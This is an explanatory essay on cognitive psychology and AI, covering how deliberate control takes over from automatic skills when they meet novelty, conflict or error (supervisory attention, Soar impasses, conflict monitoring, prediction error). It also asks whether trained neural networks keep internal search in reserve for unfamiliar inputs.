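# How deliberate control returns when automatic skills meet novelty, conflict or error, and whether trained AI systems hold a similar capacity in reserve

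## Automatic skill, deliberate control, and what it means to hold control in reserve

A commuter who has driven the same road to work for years can make the trip with little thought. Psychologists call this automatic performance, which means carrying out a practised task quickly, with little attention and little interference from other tasks. If the road is closed one morning, the driver has to fall back on deliberate control, the slow and effortful guidance of action by current goals, which can override a practised response. Researchers have studied for decades what brings deliberate control back when a routine fails. A newer question is whether trained AI systems can do anything similar when they receive inputs unlike their training data.

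Driving is a convenient example because people learn it slowly and then largely stop noticing it. Shine and Shine (2014), in *Delegation to automaticity*, describe how beginners concentrate on the car and almost nothing else, and how practice frees that attention until something unpredictable or unusually hard happens. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, volunteers drove the same simulated highway twice a day for five days. When a tone prompted them to report where their attention was, they answered "mind wandering" about 70% of the time. The researchers had made the drive dull on purpose, so the figure for real commutes is probably lower. Another way to measure automaticity is to add a second task. *Training Willpower* treats automaticity as the gradual withdrawal of effortful control. The less a task such as counting backwards interferes with driving,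 the more automatic the driving has become.

Spiers and Maguire (2008), in *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, studied what happens when drivers return to planning. Twenty licensed London taxi drivers, with an average of 18 years in the job, drove a virtual cab through a video-game copy of central London while recorded passengers requested destinations and then changed them. Each driver then watched a replay and described, moment by moment, what he had been thinking. Thoughts about the route were the most frequent kind, but the drivers' most common state was "coasting" without directed thought, which several called "automatic pilot". They planned again when they found a street blocked, when they thought of a better route and, very occasionally, when they had missed their turning. Violated expectations were the only kind of reported thought that preceded route planning more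 often than chance would predict. Drivers could report only what they noticed and could put into words, though eye tracking confirmed 94% of their reports of having looked at something.

A single action can also mix the two kinds of performance. In Schneider and Shiffrin's classic 1977 definitions, an automatic process is a sequence of steps that a particular input nearly always sets off, without active control or attention, while a controlled process is a temporary sequence that the person activates through attention. In *On Automaticity and Control*, the philosopher Wayne Wu objects that this explains automaticity by control and control by attention, so it can't help explain attention itself. Wu proposes classifying each feature of an action separately, as controlled if it results from the person's intention and automatic otherwise. The commuter intends to reach the office but does not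 intend a particular grip on the wheel. On this view even the detour is largely automatic, because the driver deliberates over the route while the steering and braking continue as before. Joshua Shepherd, replying to Wu, questions whether to divide actions this way at all, since skilled action could be seen as the model of control.

### The brain regions

Two sets of brain regions come up throughout the research. The first, the frontoparietal control regions, lie on the outer side of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes, towards the upper back of the head, and become active in many demanding tasks. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) mapped them with data from 449 people and found a core of ten areas in each hemisphere that responded to three kinds of mental demand. *Task and stimulus coding in the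 multiple-demand network* (Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this core assembles the parts of a task, such as what to look for and which rule applies, into one working structure.

The anterior cingulate cortex is on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two hemispheres face each other, and curls around the front of the fibre bundle that joins them. It responds to conflict, errors and surprise, and many researchers think it monitors performance.

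Practice usually lowers activity in both sets of regions. In *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?*, Vartanian, Replete and colleagues (2022) pooled imaging studies of training in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind. The only reliable changes were decreases in activity in frontal and parietal areas and in medial frontal cortex bordering the cingulate. *Contributions from specific and general factors to unique deficits* describes a similar change across several motor and cognitive tasks, with activity shifting from the front of the brain towards the back and the striatum, a structure deep inside the brain.

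A road block has the opposite effect. Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, found nine imaging studies of forced detours, all of which reported more activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front of the frontal lobes. According to *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, lateral prefrontal activity also rose with the number of possible paths ahead at detours in a simulated London, but not at ordinary decision points, where participants had often already planned their choice.

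### Novelty, conflict and error

Novelty, conflict and error can each interrupt automatic performance. Novelty here means that no learned response fits, conflict means that two responses compete, and error means that the response was wrong. The closed road can involve all three, since the driver has no ready-made alternative, is inclined to take the usual turn, and may do so before seeing the barrier.

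Novelty, conflict and error can each occur without the others. A driver on a first day in a strange city faces only novelty, because no habitual route competes and nothing has gone wrong yet. A driver going to the supermarket on a Saturday faces only conflict at a familiar junction where the usual way to work is left and the usual way to the supermarket is right. A driver who daydreams past the usual exit on a weekday shows error alone, since the road is familiar and there is no competing destination.

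A surprising change counts as novelty in this sense only if it requires a new response. Spiers and Gilbert give the example of a familiar bridge that has changed colour. The traveller will notice but can still take the old route, whereas a broken bridge forces a new one. In one experiment they review, people navigated a virtual route around fences that sometimes moved. The right lateral prefrontal cortex responded when the move forced a change of path, while changes in the layout alone produced responses further back in the brain.

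Much of the research on conflict uses small laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, a person sees a word and names the colour of its letters. When the word "blue" appears in red letters, the correct answer is "red", but reading is so practised that "blue" also comes to mind, and people answer more slowly and make more mistakes than they do with a neutral word. In the flanker task, a person responds to a target surrounded by distractors. For example, the middle arrow in a row of five might point left while the other four point right, and the person has to press the left key despite a tendency to follow the other arrows.

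Tasks like these also produce many errors, and researchers measure what follows them in two main ways. The error-related negativity is a negative voltage at the front of the scalp, near the midline, that peaks about 50 milliseconds after a mistaken response. Post-error slowing is the slower responding that often follows a mistake. LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues (2023), in *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, report an unresolved dispute over whether the voltage reflects the error itself or competition between the response made and the response required. The flanker task makes this hard to settle, because a wrong key press there usually involves conflict too.

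### A reserve, in people and in machines

A trained neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, may act from a learned mapping that goes straight from situation to action, because training has already found good actions. Or it may compute an answer on the spot by internal search, which means generating options, evaluating them against an objective and picking one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a trained network that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer. They point out that good results do not show that a system is searching, since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. *GADAR* (2026), a study of planning software, describes a trade-off in which classical planners are general because they search, while learned policies react quickly but are specialized.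 Language models are harder to classify, because they can write out their reasoning as text or plan within their hidden activations, which *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that latent planning increased with size in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but that even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. It remains unclear whether a network that relies on learned mappings for familiar inputs holds search in reserve for unfamiliar ones.

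From here on, a reserve means a general capacity that is idle or nearly idle on familiar inputs and comes into use on unfamiliar ones. Norman and Shallice's well-known model of attention includes such a reserve, a general supervisory system for occasions when routine is likely to fail. Many weaker arrangements would also get the driver to the office, so a test has to distinguish a reserve from these. The five conditions below are this report's own test, not a standard from the literature, and later sections apply them to the evidence.

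1. The capacity is little used on familiar inputs. A driver who plotted every journey from scratch would cope well with a closed road and would have nothing in reserve. "Little" is a matter of degree, since the London taxi drivers planned often in a city that they knew thoroughly.

2. A signal computed at the time recruits it. For the commuter this is something like the mismatch between the expected road and the barrier. If a colleague has phoned ahead with a new route, or a user has switched an AI system into a longer reasoning mode, the decision came from outside. Evidence of switching is not enough either. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, examined Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on programming problems that it could already solve. It moved between planning ahead and improvising across similar problems. They did not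 sort the problems by familiarity, so what sets off the planning is still an open question.

3. It serves many tasks. Someone who has memorised one diversion has a spare habit, good for that road and no other. Even in the brain, generality has limits. Shashidhara and colleagues note that working memory, task switching and stopping a response activate partly overlapping areas of the frontoparietal core, with each leaning towards different neighbouring regions.

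4. It improves the outcome. Slowing down after a mistake looks like care, yet LoTemplio and colleagues cite many studies that found no gain in accuracy on the next trial, and some researchers regard the slowing as a disruption. There is a sharper case in chess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked inside the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero as it chose moves without the program's usual external search. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move and the final output did not, usually because a quieter move had replaced it. The network's internal look-ahead was working normally on these puzzles, and it still played the wrong move.

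5. Removing it harms unfamiliar cases more than familiar ones. Brain damage, brain stimulation and the deletion of parts of a network can all put this to the test. Equal harm would suggest a component that every task needs. Unfamiliar tasks are usually harder as well, however, and general damage may show up on hard tasks first, so a convincing comparison has to match the difficulty.

Few experiments can check all of this at once. For instance, a brain scan can show that activity rises when the commuter reaches a detour, but not whether the commuter needed that activity to find the way. A reserve can also be unreliable. The commuter may still turn towards the closed road out of habit with the detour sign in full view, and how often that happens matters as much as whether the capacity exists.

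## The supervisory attention model

The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed the general supervisory system mentioned above. In *Attention to Action* (1980), they argued that well-learned actions can run by themselves, and that people need deliberate attention mainly to change a plan, do something new or stop themselves doing something habitual. According to Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Norman wanted to explain slips such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and arriving at the office, while Shallice wanted to understand what the frontal lobes do. Their report was unusual enough that they had trouble publishing it in a journal, and it eventually came out as a book chapter.

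### How schemas compete

The model divides skilled action into stored units called schemas. A high-level schema, which Norman and Shallice call a source schema, activates the component schemas beneath it. The driving schema, for example, activates schemas for steering, accelerating, overtaking and turning, and these activate smaller ones such as braking, changing gear and signalling.

A schema is in one of three states. A dormant schema sits in long-term memory and has no effect on what the person is doing. An activated schema is ready for use and has an activation value that can rise or fall. A selected schema has passed its threshold and controls thought or movement. It then keeps running, even if its activation falls, until it reaches its goal, is switched off, or lacks something it needs, perhaps because a more active schema is using it.

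A schema gets part of its activation from its source schema and part from how well the situation matches its trigger conditions, the circumstances in which its action is appropriate. A closer match gives more activation. For instance, a green light adds to the activation of the schema for moving off. Each schema can have its own threshold, which may fall with use.

Activated schemas also affect one another, mostly by inhibition. Norman and Shallice call this automatic competition contention scheduling. It has to prevent conflicting actions while allowing compatible ones. In their example, a skilled typist typing "very" can move the left middle finger towards the "e" while the left index finger is still on the "v", but the "r" has to wait because it also needs the index finger. Schemas that need the same parts of the body or mind should therefore inhibit each other, though Norman and Shallice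 leave open how strongly.

In a well-practised task, the schemas and the mental processes they use form a horizontal thread, which can run from perception to movement without attention. Several of these threads can run at once. Vertical threads cut across them and raise or lower the activation of particular schemas. One is motivation, which works slowly in favour of long-term goals. The other is deliberate attention, which comes from the supervisory attentional system (the supervisor).

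Suppose, with invented numbers, the commuter is back at the Saturday junction where the routes to work and the shop split. Before the two schemas affect each other, "drive to work" has an activation of 0.8, because everything in view matches its trigger conditions, and "drive to the shop" has 0.6. Both have a threshold of 0.7, so without supervision only "drive to work" exceeds it, and the commuter drives to the office.

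Suppose the supervisor raises "drive to the shop" by 0.3, to 0.9. Both schemas are above the threshold, so the result depends on inhibition. If the stronger schema takes 0.2 off the weaker one, "drive to work" falls to 0.6 and the driver turns for the shop. The boost lasts only as long as the attention does. If the driver's mind wanders just before the junction, "drive to the shop" drops back to 0.6 and the driver heads for work out of habit. Norman and Shallice describe a similar lapse, in which one of them decided to eat no more of a very rich dessert and then ate it.

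Attention can also be too weak to change which action is selected. If "drive to work" stood at 1.0, a boost of 0.3 would raise "drive to the shop" only to 0.9. Norman and Shallice explain the Stroop task in the same way, arguing that a strongly triggered response can intrude even while the person is attending to something else.

### When routine selection is likely to fail

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of situation that seem to require the supervisor:

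- Planning or making a decision, because no existing schema will achieve the goal.
- Troubleshooting, which they define as planning applied to an action already under way after an unexpected error.
- Carrying out a new or poorly learned sequence, for which the schemas and their triggers are still undeveloped.
- Doing something dangerous or technically difficult.
- Overcoming a strong habit or resisting a temptation.

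They based the list on what people notice about their own attention, not on experiments. It is meant to cover situations in which contention scheduling, left alone, is apt to lead to error. Danger fits this less well than the others. A driver on an icy bridge may be quite likely to do the right thing from habit, but should pay attention because a mistake would be so dangerous.

The closed road from the previous section would require planning and troubleshooting, which the model does not fully explain. The supervisor is a general-purpose mechanism with limited capacity, and it influences actions only by changing the activation values of schemas, not by selecting an action directly. That is enough on the Saturday trip, where a schema for the right route already exists and needs more activation. At the road block there may be no schema for the detour, and adding activation to the existing ones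 will not produce a route. Norman and Shallice recognise that people must be able to build new schemas from old ones, and they assign this to the supervisor, but they do not describe how it would work.

Much of the model nevertheless matches the definition of a reserve. The same supervisor serves every task, and Norman and Shallice expect its decisions to be better in general than the unguided results of contention scheduling. They also expect experience to reduce the need for the supervisor. Practice fills gaps in a schema, so fewer steps need help, and fits its triggers more closely to the situations that occur. A practised schema also uses fewer mental processes, so it conflicts less with other tasks. The supervisor need not stop contributing entirely, however. The model treats will as a matter of degree, measured by how much activation or inhibition the supervisor supplies, and lifting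 an arm may require almost none.

There are good reasons not to use deliberate control all the time. A person who applies it to a normally automatic task gives less weight to triggers in the surroundings, and Norman and Shallice predict that the person will adjust to them less finely. The person also has to attend to the schemas one after another, which makes the action slower and less smooth. Later researchers have tested this prediction on skilled performers. Capacity is also limited, so two tasks that both need attention must either alternate or run in exact synchrony under a single higher schema.

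The model also implies that attention matters most when an action starts or stops, because that is when a person selects what to do. In experiments that Norman and Shallice cite, people responded to a signal more slowly at the start or end of a movement than in the middle. The delay at the end disappeared when a physical stop ended the movement, so that the person did not have to select an action to halt it.

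### A simulation of making coffee

The theory had existed only in words for twenty years when Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, implemented its routine half as a computer program. The program made instant coffee from a simulated hospital breakfast tray of 13 objects. It had 22 schemas, including some irrelevant to the task, such as eating from a spoon. Activation ranged from 0 to 1, with a resting value of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.6.

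On each cycle the program updated every schema's activation based on higher-level schemas, the objects on the tray, competing schemas and the schema's own current activation, plus a little random noise. A schema's activation tended to sustain itself. Cooper and Shallice also gave the schemas explicit goals, which the original theory had left to the supervisor. When the program had achieved all the goals within a schema, it inhibited that schema so that another could take over. In a typical run it made the coffee in 12 actions and 397 cycles. It tore open the coffee packet, poured in the coffee, and added a spoonful of sugar and then milk.

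Cooper and Shallice next varied how much higher-level schemas influenced the program relative to the objects, running 50 trials at each setting. On a scale from 0 (only the objects had influence) to 1 (only the higher-level schemas did), the program worked without error between about 0.75 and 0.95. Between 0.60 and 0.75 it left out steps and repeated others, much as some patients with brain damage do. Below 0.35 it mostly picked things up and put them down. The match with patients was incomplete, because the two whose errors researchers had studied most closely often substituted one object for another, and the scoring showed hardly any such errors in the program.

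These errors arose without any simulated supervisor. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues had already argued that a lapse in a routine task could be a loss of control within the routine system itself, and Cooper and Shallice accept this as a weakness of the original account. When a commuter drives to the office on a Saturday by mistake, the cause may therefore be that the higher-level schema for the intended trip was too weak, rather than a failure of supervision.

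Cooper and Shallice also tested slowness, by reducing how strongly schemas sustain their own activation relative to the inhibition between them. The average wait before the first action rose from about 113 cycles to 1,439, while the rest of the task slowed only from 390 cycles to 445. The long wait disappeared when a fixed order of steps left fewer schemas competing at the start. A pause before a difficult choice is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor has intervened, because competition within the routine system can also cause a pause.

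The program lacks most of what it would need to handle a road block. It does not learn, and objects cannot unexpectedly appear on the tray or vanish from it. Cooper and Shallice also left out error monitoring and correction, which they assign to the supervisor. Other researchers have built versions with both levels. *Executive Attention, Task Selection and Attention-based Learning*, for example, describes a neural network, based on the model, that controls both the automatic and the willed actions of a simulated robot.

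### How the supervisor would know that it is needed

The weakest part of the 1980 theory is its account of what would bring the supervisor into use. Norman and Shallice write that the supervisor can monitor ongoing activity and has access to information about which schemas have been selected. They also mention situations that a person judges to be dangerous, and planning when it is clear that no existing schema will do. They do not explain how the person makes these judgements.

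Some process has to judge when routine action is inadequate. If the supervisor makes these judgments, it has to monitor routine action all the time, so it is not idle. If another process makes them, that process needs its own explanation. The difficulty is smaller if monitoring takes little effort and intervening takes much more, because then only intervening would count as the reserve. But Norman and Shallice do not separate monitoring from intervening.

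The model contains quantities that could signal a need for deliberate control. In a novel situation, perhaps no schema reaches its threshold, and in a conflict, two incompatible schemas are active together. Errors are harder to detect, because the result must be compared with the goal, and the original routine system had no separate record of goals. Very strong habits are harder still, because they can win so quickly that there is little competition to detect. A driver who meant to stop at the shop may miss the turning without any sense of difficulty. Two decades later, *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) still called the detection of a need for control "a neglected question", and proposed that the brain detects this need partly by monitoring conflict.

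### Allport's objection

The psychologist Alan Allport rejected the idea of a general supervisor, and in 1980 he criticised a wide range of attention theories for assuming a general-purpose central processor with limited capacity. Experiments he had published with Barbara Antonis and Pat Reynolds in 1972 gave him reason to doubt that such a processor exists. People repeated back a stream of speech while doing a second demanding task of a different kind, such as playing the piano. After very little practice, they could do both together almost as well as separately. This should have been impossible if both tasks depended on a single central channel already filled by speech.

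Norman and Shallice agreed with much of this. Their horizontal threads use whatever mental processes a task requires, and practised threads can run side by side without passing through a central processor. They kept one general mechanism, but limited it to biasing the competition. They found some support for it in Allport's own piano experiments. The most competent pianist was the only one who showed no interference. The others had what Allport called "moments of emergency", when the music required technique they had not practised enough. In Norman and Shallice's model, these moments require the supervisor. This is close to what we would expect if deliberate control is held in reserve, but the explanation came after the results, and the clearest case is a single pianist.

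Allport (2017) was not satisfied with this answer. *The ups and downs of cognitive psychology* compares the supervisor to an "obliging Auntie" who comes whenever the children do something non-routine or dangerous. He argues that no experiment could show that Auntie does not exist, because nobody has specified what she does or how. In his view, control is an outcome rather than a cause, and it emerges from many biases acting together, including the surroundings, current goals, emotions and the person's whole history.

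Allport supports this with experiments in which people switch between two tasks. With Stroop words, switching to the easy task of reading the word slows people more than switching to the hard task of naming the colour. Many psychologists took the delay after a switch as the time that a central system needs to set up the new task, but on that account one would expect the harder task to take longer to set up. The delay also depends on the particular stimulus. A single earlier encounter with it in the other task can double the delay, even hundreds of trials later.

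These results are a good reason not to use switching delays to measure how long a supervisor takes to act, but they do not rule out a supervisor. Norman and Shallice's supervisor only adds to or subtracts from activations that already depend on memory and surroundings, so leftover biases are compatible with their model. They also cite an experiment in which a bias outlasted the attention that had produced it. But a theory that can accommodate results this easily is also hard to refute, as Allport complained.

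### Dividing the supervisor

Baddeley, who had adopted the supervisor as the "central executive" in his theory of working memory, concedes that it could be seen as a homunculus, a little person in the head who does the thinking the theory was supposed to explain. He defends the homunculus as a temporary label for an unsolved problem, provided that researchers explain its jobs one at a time until it can "retire". The jobs he proposed were focusing attention, dividing it between tasks, switching it, and working with long-term memory.

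The results were mixed. People with Alzheimer's disease had particular trouble dividing attention between two tasks, even when Baddeley and his colleagues had adjusted each task to the person's ability. Switching between tasks looked less like a single capacity, and Baddeley now thinks people may do it in several ways. Still, his later work led him back to the idea of a single executive with limited capacity, which a person can direct towards either perception or internal processing.

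Shallice and Burgess (1996), in *The domain of supervisory processes and temporal organization of behaviour*, argued that Shallice's supervisory system consists of separable processes. Their evidence included two tests on which patients with frontal lobe damage do badly. In the Hayling test, a person has to finish a sentence with a word that does not fit, and in the Brixton test, they have to work out the rule by which a coloured circle moves. The patients' scores on different measures correlated only weakly, which would not be expected if damage to a single supervisor explained all the scores. Noisy tests can also produce weak correlations, so this evidence needs support from elsewhere.

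In *The Fractionation of Supervisory Control*, Shallice (2004) assigned different supervisory functions to different parts of the prefrontal cortex. The left lateral area biases lower-level systems, and the right lateral area checks whether behaviour matches the person's goals. The area at the very front handles changes of mental mode, such as when someone remembers to carry out an earlier intention. *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson's disease* summarises a related scheme with three processes in different frontal areas. Energization starts and sustains a response, task-setting links situations to the right responses, and monitoring checks performance.

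Checking has to continue during routine action to catch problems, whereas biasing could stay idle until checking finds one. A search for a reserve should therefore consider that a brain region active on familiar tasks might belong to the same control system as one that becomes active only on unfamiliar tasks. Whether checking is general and whether biasing is general are also separate questions.

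Researchers still debate whether control comes from several distinct processes working together or emerges from the rest of the mind, as Allport believes (Cooper, 2010, *Cognitive Control*). One way to make progress is to build a model of the proposed processes and see whether they are enough to produce human behaviour. *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* simulates people trying to produce numbers at random, a task usually thought to need a great deal of control. Several different processes together reproduced human performance without a single general supervisor. The paper calls the model preliminary, partly because it simply assumes that monitoring would block an answer such as 25 when the allowed numbers ran from 0 to 9.

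## Models of the signal that calls control back

Norman and Shallice did not explain how the mind detects that routine action is inadequate. Botvinick and colleagues began their 2001 paper with this gap. Without an account of detection, they argued, control remains a homunculus that "just knows" when to step in. They wanted to know what triggers control, what adjusts its strength during a task, and what withdraws it as the task becomes automatic. People often can't tell in advance how much control a task will need. In the Stroop task, for example, interference is larger on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones, which suggests that people recruit control after they encounter difficulty.

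A good model of this signal has to name a quantity that a brain or a program could compute from the information it has at the time. Researchers have proposed several, and a difficult case helps to compare them. Suppose the council has made a commuter's usual left turn a no-entry street overnight, and the junction looks the same except for one small sign. The commuter needs a new response, but only turning left comes to mind, so nothing competes with the habit.

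### Impasses in Soar

*SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) describes a program intended as a foundation for general intelligence. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes on which many different tasks can run. Its long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules. On each cycle, all the rules that match the current situation fire together. Some propose operators, which are possible actions or mental steps. Others add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another. A fixed procedure then examines the preferences, and if they single out one operator, Soar applies it without search.

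Soar reaches an impasse when its rules don't determine what to do next. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) lists three kinds for the current version: no rule proposes an operator, the rules propose several operators but don't settle which to choose, or Soar selects an operator but has no rules for carrying it out. Each kind automatically opens a subgoal, a separate workspace where Soar can look for the missing knowledge by planning, searching its memory or imagining the results of different options. A subgoal can reach its own impasse, which opens another subgoal beneath it.

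Laird and colleagues illustrate this with the eight puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board to reach a target arrangement. At one point three moves are possible and no rule favours any of them. Soar opens a subgoal and tries each move internally. A move scores 1 if it brings a tile into its target position, −1 if it takes a tile out of that position, and 0 if the tile is out of place both before and after. Moving a tile down scores 1, and the other two moves score −1 because each would shift a tile already in place. Soar therefore creates a preference for moving down, which resolves the impasse and closes the subgoal.

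Soar also stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the result to find which features of the original situation the result depended on. These features become the conditions of the new rule, and the preference becomes its action. The next time the same features occur, the rule fires immediately and there is no impasse.

Chunking can greatly reduce the work Soar does to solve a problem. On one eight puzzle, Soar examined 20 states with chunking off, 15 with it on, and 10 when it solved the same puzzle again. Chunking helped even on the first attempt because rules learned from early moves applied to later ones. Laird and colleagues also rebuilt part of R1, a commercial program for configuring computers. A version without expert advice about which options to prefer took 1,731 decisions on one task with chunking off, 485 with it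 on, and 7 on a repeat.

Soar therefore keeps search in reserve by design. It solves familiar problems without searching and starts to search again on unfamiliar ones, in response to a signal it computes at the time. The same mechanism works for puzzles and computer configuration, and it finds solutions that the rules alone would miss. Without subgoals, Soar would presumably choose at random or stop when its knowledge ran out, as Laird says many AI systems do.

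However, Soar uses the same rules and decision procedure inside a subgoal as outside it, so it has no separate reserve component that switches on only for unfamiliar problems. Laird contrasts this with architectures that have a special module for reasoning about their own reasoning. An impasse also does not always indicate novelty. If the same operator stays selected for several cycles, the action may just take time, and Soar then usually waits.

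The impasse signal's weakness is that a bad rule can prevent it. Laird gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward while its path is clear. When an obstacle appears, the rule no longer matches and its proposal disappears, as it should. But Laird and colleagues explain that a learned rule ignores any feature its conditions do not test. Suppose the commuter's rule is "at this junction, on the way to work, turn left". There was no sign when the commuter learned the route, so the rule does not test for one. On the morning of the change, the rule matches as usual, no other rule conflicts with it, and no impasse occurs.

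This happened in tests of the computer-configuring version, where rules that were too general sometimes sent the search down a wrong path, and getting back took time. The 1987 program also could not correct such a rule after learning it. Laird reports that a complete redesign of chunking now produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the subgoal and no more general than they should be. That should prevent many bad rules, but it does not help if the reasoning left out a circumstance that had never come up.

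### Conflict between responses

Botvinick and colleagues noted that some of Soar's impasses are conflicts between options, and proposed that the brain uses conflict as a general sign that it needs more control. By response conflict they meant the simultaneous activation of responses that a person cannot make together. To measure it, they took their criteria from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who had worked on the problem around 1960. The measure should rise with the activation of the competing responses and with their number, and it should be highest when the competitors are equally active. They chose Hopfield energy, a quantity from the theory of neural networks:

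E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j. Units that represent incompatible responses inhibit each other, so the weight between them is negative and the minus sign in front makes the energy positive. The double sum counts every pair twice. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) point out in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* that counting each pair once is enough when the inhibition is equal in both directions.

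Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a reimplementation of the Stroop simulation, has two response units that inhibit each other with a weight of −2. Counting the pair once, the energy is twice the product of their activations:

| Activation of "red" | Activation of "blue" | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
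| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 |

The second and third rows have the same total activation, but the even split produces almost three times as much conflict. The energy in the first row is zero because only one response is active, and it would be zero whether or not "red" was the correct answer.

A second equation turns conflict into control:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The constants α and β scale the conflict to a suitable range, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past trials get. In an invented example with λ = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0 and control at 0.4, a trial with a conflict of 1.62 raises control to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.62 = 1.01. If the next trial has a conflict of only 0.18, control falls back to about 0.60, so the same rule describes how control begins, adjusts and fades. With λ at 0.95,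 the first trial would have raised control only to about 0.46.

Botvinick and colleagues added this loop to three existing simulations. In the flanker task, control focused attention on the middle of the display. After a trial with conflicting flankers, the simulation responded faster if the next trial also had conflict and slower if it did not, as people do. In the Stroop task, interference shrank when conflicting words were more common. In a simple choice task, conflict made the simulation respond more cautiously, which slowed it down after errors.

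The last result depends on treating an error as a kind of conflict. In these simulations, random noise can push the wrong response over its threshold before the network has finished processing the stimulus. Processing continues and activates the right response while the wrong one is still active, so conflict peaks just after the mistake. On a difficult trial that ends correctly, conflict peaks before the response. If this account is right, the brain needs no separate error detector. Researchers can test the predicted timing with electrical recordings.

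The simulations used a λ of 0.5 for the flanker task, 0.95 for the Stroop task and 0.75 for the choice task. Botvinick and colleagues found that the general pattern of results did not depend much on the exact settings. Still, the theory does not explain why control should carry over more from one trial to the next in some tasks than in others.

Unfamiliar situations often do produce conflict. One of their simulations read four-letter words. Energy rose only briefly when the input was the whole word "FISH". When the input was just the first two letters, the simulation activated "FISH", "FIND", "FINE" and "FIRE" together, and the energy was higher and lasted longer. A new situation that partly matches many habits would therefore register as conflict. But the no-entry street matches one habit almost perfectly. With "turn left" at 0.9 and every alternative at zero, the energy is zero and the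 level of control does not change.

More control in these simulations means more attention to the relevant part of the display, stronger support for the current task, or greater caution. None of these creates a response that the network did not already have. The activation that Norman and Shallice's supervisor adds has the same limit, whereas a tie between options in Soar can start a search.

Blais and colleagues raised a different objection, that control seems to adapt to particular items. They built on a Stroop experiment by Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels (2003). Word and colour matched on half of all trials, but some words usually appeared in their own colour and others usually in a different one. The Stroop effect, measured here as the difference in speed between mismatched and matched trials, was larger for the words that usually matched. The two kinds of word were mixed together, so people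 could not prepare for either kind before it appeared.

Botvinick and colleagues proposed a rule that sets a single level of control for all colours and carries it over to the next trial, whatever word comes up. Blais and colleagues tested such a rule on 1,000 simulated lists. The Stroop effect was nearly the same for the mostly matching words (164.2 processing cycles) as for the others (163.5). When they changed the simulation so that conflict adjusted only the connection for the colour that had just appeared, the effects became 191.5 and 161.3 cycles, a clear difference in the right direction.

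The revised simulation still uses conflict as its signal, so the result does not count against conflict monitoring as a way of detecting trouble, but it does cast doubt on how general the resulting control is. Interference shrinks when a whole list contains many conflicting words. Botvinick and colleagues attributed this to a general increase in control, but Blais and colleagues suggest that item-by-item control could also explain it. If so, some of what looks like a general reserve is something people have learned about particular stimuli, and it would not help with a stimulus they have never seen.

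### Error and surprise

On the conflict account, an error matters only because of the competition around it. In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the brain instead responds to signs that things are going worse than expected. They based this on reinforcement learning, the theory of how people, animals and machines learn from reward. Its central quantity is the prediction error, in the simplest case the reward received minus the reward expected. If someone expects a reward of 0.9 and gets nothing, the prediction error is −0.9. If they expected only 0.2, it is −0.2, so a failure they largely expected produces little signal.

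In Holroyd and Coles's account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to predict how events will turn out. When the predicted outcome gets worse, cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine briefly fire less. This dip reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, where it produces the error-related negativity. The dip also teaches the anterior cingulate which of several systems should control movement. The signal comes earlier as a person learns. A beginner who does not know which key is correct discovers a mistake only from the feedback, while someone who has learned the rule can register it as soon as the finger moves.

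William Alexander and Joshua Brown broadened the idea in 2011. In their model, the anterior cingulate and the area around it learn to predict the outcomes of actions, good or bad, and respond most strongly when an expected outcome fails to occur. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) describes surprise in such models as the absolute value of the prediction error, so expecting 0.1 and getting 1 is as surprising as expecting 0.9 and getting 0.

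These accounts make different predictions when an outcome arrives some time after a choice. If someone picks one of two boxes and opens it ten seconds later, any competition between "left" and "right" is over by then, so conflict monitoring gives no reason to expect a signal when the box opens. Holroyd and Coles would expect one if the person was hoping for a coin and the box is empty. Alexander and Brown would also expect one if the person finds a coin in a box that is nearly always empty.

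In other cases the accounts predict the same result for different reasons. The anterior cingulate responds more strongly to conflicting Stroop trials when they are rare. Botvinick and colleagues attribute this to control slackening during the easy trials, which makes the conflict worse when it comes. The stronger response could also reflect surprise at a rare event. Vriens and colleagues note that expectation and surprise together were enough to explain many findings about this region, including its activity when responses compete. A test that separates the accounts therefore has to vary competition while keeping the different kinds of trial equally common.

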